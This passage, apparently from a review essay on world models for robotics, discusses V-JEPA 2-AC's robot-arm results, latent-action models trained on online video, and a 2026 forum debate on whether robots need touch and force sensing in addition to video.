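In 2025, Assran and colleagues at Meta tried the same combination of plentiful video and few action records on real robots. They used more than a million hours of online video to train V-JEPA 2 to predict features. They then froze its encoder and trained a new predictor on about 62 hours of robot arm recordings, which included the arm's position and movements. The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, later failed to adapt its plans to a concrete wall in the tests by Thorpe and colleagues.

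To use it, someone gives the robot a photograph of the goal. The model predicts the features that would follow from many possible sequences of movements, and a planner picks the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the features of the photograph. The robot makes the first movement and plans again. Assran and colleagues tested it in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data, with ten attempts per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a robot model trained to imitate recorded actions:

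| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move a cup while holding it | 75% | 15% |
| Move a box while holding it | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

These results show that a model can learn to control a robot from very few action records if it has already been trained on a great deal of video. V-JEPA 2 had more than 16,000 hours of ordinary video for every hour of robot data. But the results don't show how much the video contributed, because Octo differs from V-JEPA 2-AC in its method as well as its training. To measure that, researchers would need to train a version of V-JEPA 2-AC on the 62 hours of robot data alone.

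The team also tested the video generator Cosmos in one of the laboratories, after training it further on robot data. With Cosmos planning its movements, the robot reached the target position in 80% of attempts but never completed a pick-and-place task. Cosmos took about four minutes to plan each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC, even though it considered only a tenth as many options. Its failures may therefore be due as much to its slowness as to gaps in its knowledge of physics.

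For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers helped V-JEPA 2-AC by giving its planner photographs of two intermediate steps as well as the goal. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. The model didn't receive the camera's pose, so it had to infer from the image which directions were left and forward for the arm. A model with an accurate 3D representation of the scene should depend much less on the camera's position.

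### Successors trained without action labels

V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor learned the effects of actions entirely from labelled robot data. In *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) trained the predictor on ordinary video too. They kept V-JEPA 2's encoder frozen and learned latent actions from a large collection of YouTube videos, where everything from people dancing to cars entering the frame counts as an action.

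Codes limited by noise or sparsity could represent a person walking into a room, but codes restricted to a fixed set of values could not. A code inferred from one video also worked in another; for example, the code for someone entering the frame could make a person enter a different scene. Because the videos did not share a common body, the codes mostly represented changes at particular places in the picture, relative to the camera.

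To control robots, the team trained a small network to translate known commands into codes. The world model had learned only from natural video, yet it planned manipulation and navigation tasks almost as well as models trained on labelled data from those tasks.

Either of two differences could explain why Garrido's method coped with messier video than Nikulin's. First, the systems translate in opposite directions. Nikulin's agent has to read an action from a code that may also describe the background, while Garrido's planner starts from a command and looks up a code that produces its effect, so it doesn't need the codes for passing cars. Second, Garrido and colleagues predict features instead of pixels, which should reduce the noise before any translation. Their robots still needed some labelled actions to train the translator, so they didn't learn control from video alone.

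DreamDojo applies the idea to a video generator. Its developers trained it on 44,000 hours of video of people doing everyday tasks, using latent actions in place of the missing labels. Yoo and colleagues describe how developers then adapt it to generate what a robot would see after given actions. The training videos show much more contact between hands and objects than typical online footage, so any advantage over other generators could come from the choice of footage as well as from the latent actions.

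### Why the kitten experiment has no exact equivalent for networks

Held and Hein gave two kittens the same views but let only one of them choose where to go. The same experiment on two networks would show no difference, because networks that start from the same weights and receive the same frames in the same order with the same loss end up identical, even if one of them chose the frames. Choosing can help a network only by changing the data it receives or by adding a record of the choice to its inputs.

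A useful experiment would therefore keep the number of frames fixed and compare three kinds of training data:

- footage that other people or programs chose, without action records
- the same footage with action records
- footage that the learner chose for itself, with action records

Comparing the first two would show the value of the labels, and comparing the last two would show the value of control. Few experiments come close to this full comparison, and none discussed here makes it with a large video model. Nikulin's comparison tests the value of the labels in simulation. The experiments on virtual chicks show that the choice of views matters, but a random program chose the views.

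Being able to choose its actions could well help a learner more than a small experiment would suggest. The learner can look for cases that its model predicts badly, such as a box that might be full or empty, whereas more footage chosen by others may mostly repeat what the model already predicts well. The agents in Lampinen's study learned from recordings how to experiment, but they still had to act to discover how a new system worked.

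### The case for touch and force

At a Shanghai forum on world models in July 2026, speakers from several robotics companies argued that the main problem with video is that it lacks physical signals (transcript in Huxiu's *六条路线，一个共识*, 2026). Wang Hao, chief technology officer of X Square Robot, was about 90% confident that trying to understand the physical world from pure video would turn out to be a serious mistake unless models also received more physical information. Xia Zhongpu of Wujie Dongli named force and touch as the missing data, and Shen Yujun of Ant Lingbo predicted that touch would separate physical world models from video generators.

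These are informed opinions from people who build robots, and the 90% is a personal estimate. Wang also said the field had been right to make predicting the future a main part of training. So the dispute at the forum was more about what input models should receive than about whether prediction is a good way to learn.

A robot can do some useful work without touch. Using V-JEPA 2-AC, a robot with one camera and a record of its arm's position, but no force or touch sensors, picked up and placed a cup in 80% of attempts. But a sturdy cup can withstand a wide range of grip forces. If it slips below 3 newtons and breaks only above 50, a fixed grip of 15 newtons will always work. The robot would need to know quite precisely how hard it is pressing to hold an object that slips below 3 newtons and breaks above 4. A camera can show that the object has started to slip, but by then the robot has little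 time to react, and pressing too hard may not be visible until the object cracks.

Brown University's article compares even the most advanced robot hands to a dog's jaw or an infant monkey's hand. It treats simple robot tasks as a separate case.

Tan and colleagues' experiment with a simulated robot finger provides the best controlled evidence, because all their models received the finger's actions and the comparison isolates the effect of touch. Predicting touch helped far more with stiffness than with mass or drag, so touch seems to matter most for properties that show up mainly during contact.

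Senses other than vision can also help with geometry. The Brown article mentions the V-HOP project, which combines touch with readings of the hand's position to work out a held object's position and orientation. A robot's joint readings are also in real units. If its fingertip touches both ends of a box, the distance between the two positions gives the box's length in metres, which resolves the scale ambiguity in video.

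Ren Guanghui of the robot maker AgiBot complained at the forum that generators such as Sora and Cosmos 3 show grippers that miss an object and lift it anyway, or a packed box that turns out to be empty when someone opens it. Neither happens in ordinary footage of grippers and boxes, so a model could learn to avoid these contact errors by watching, without touch.
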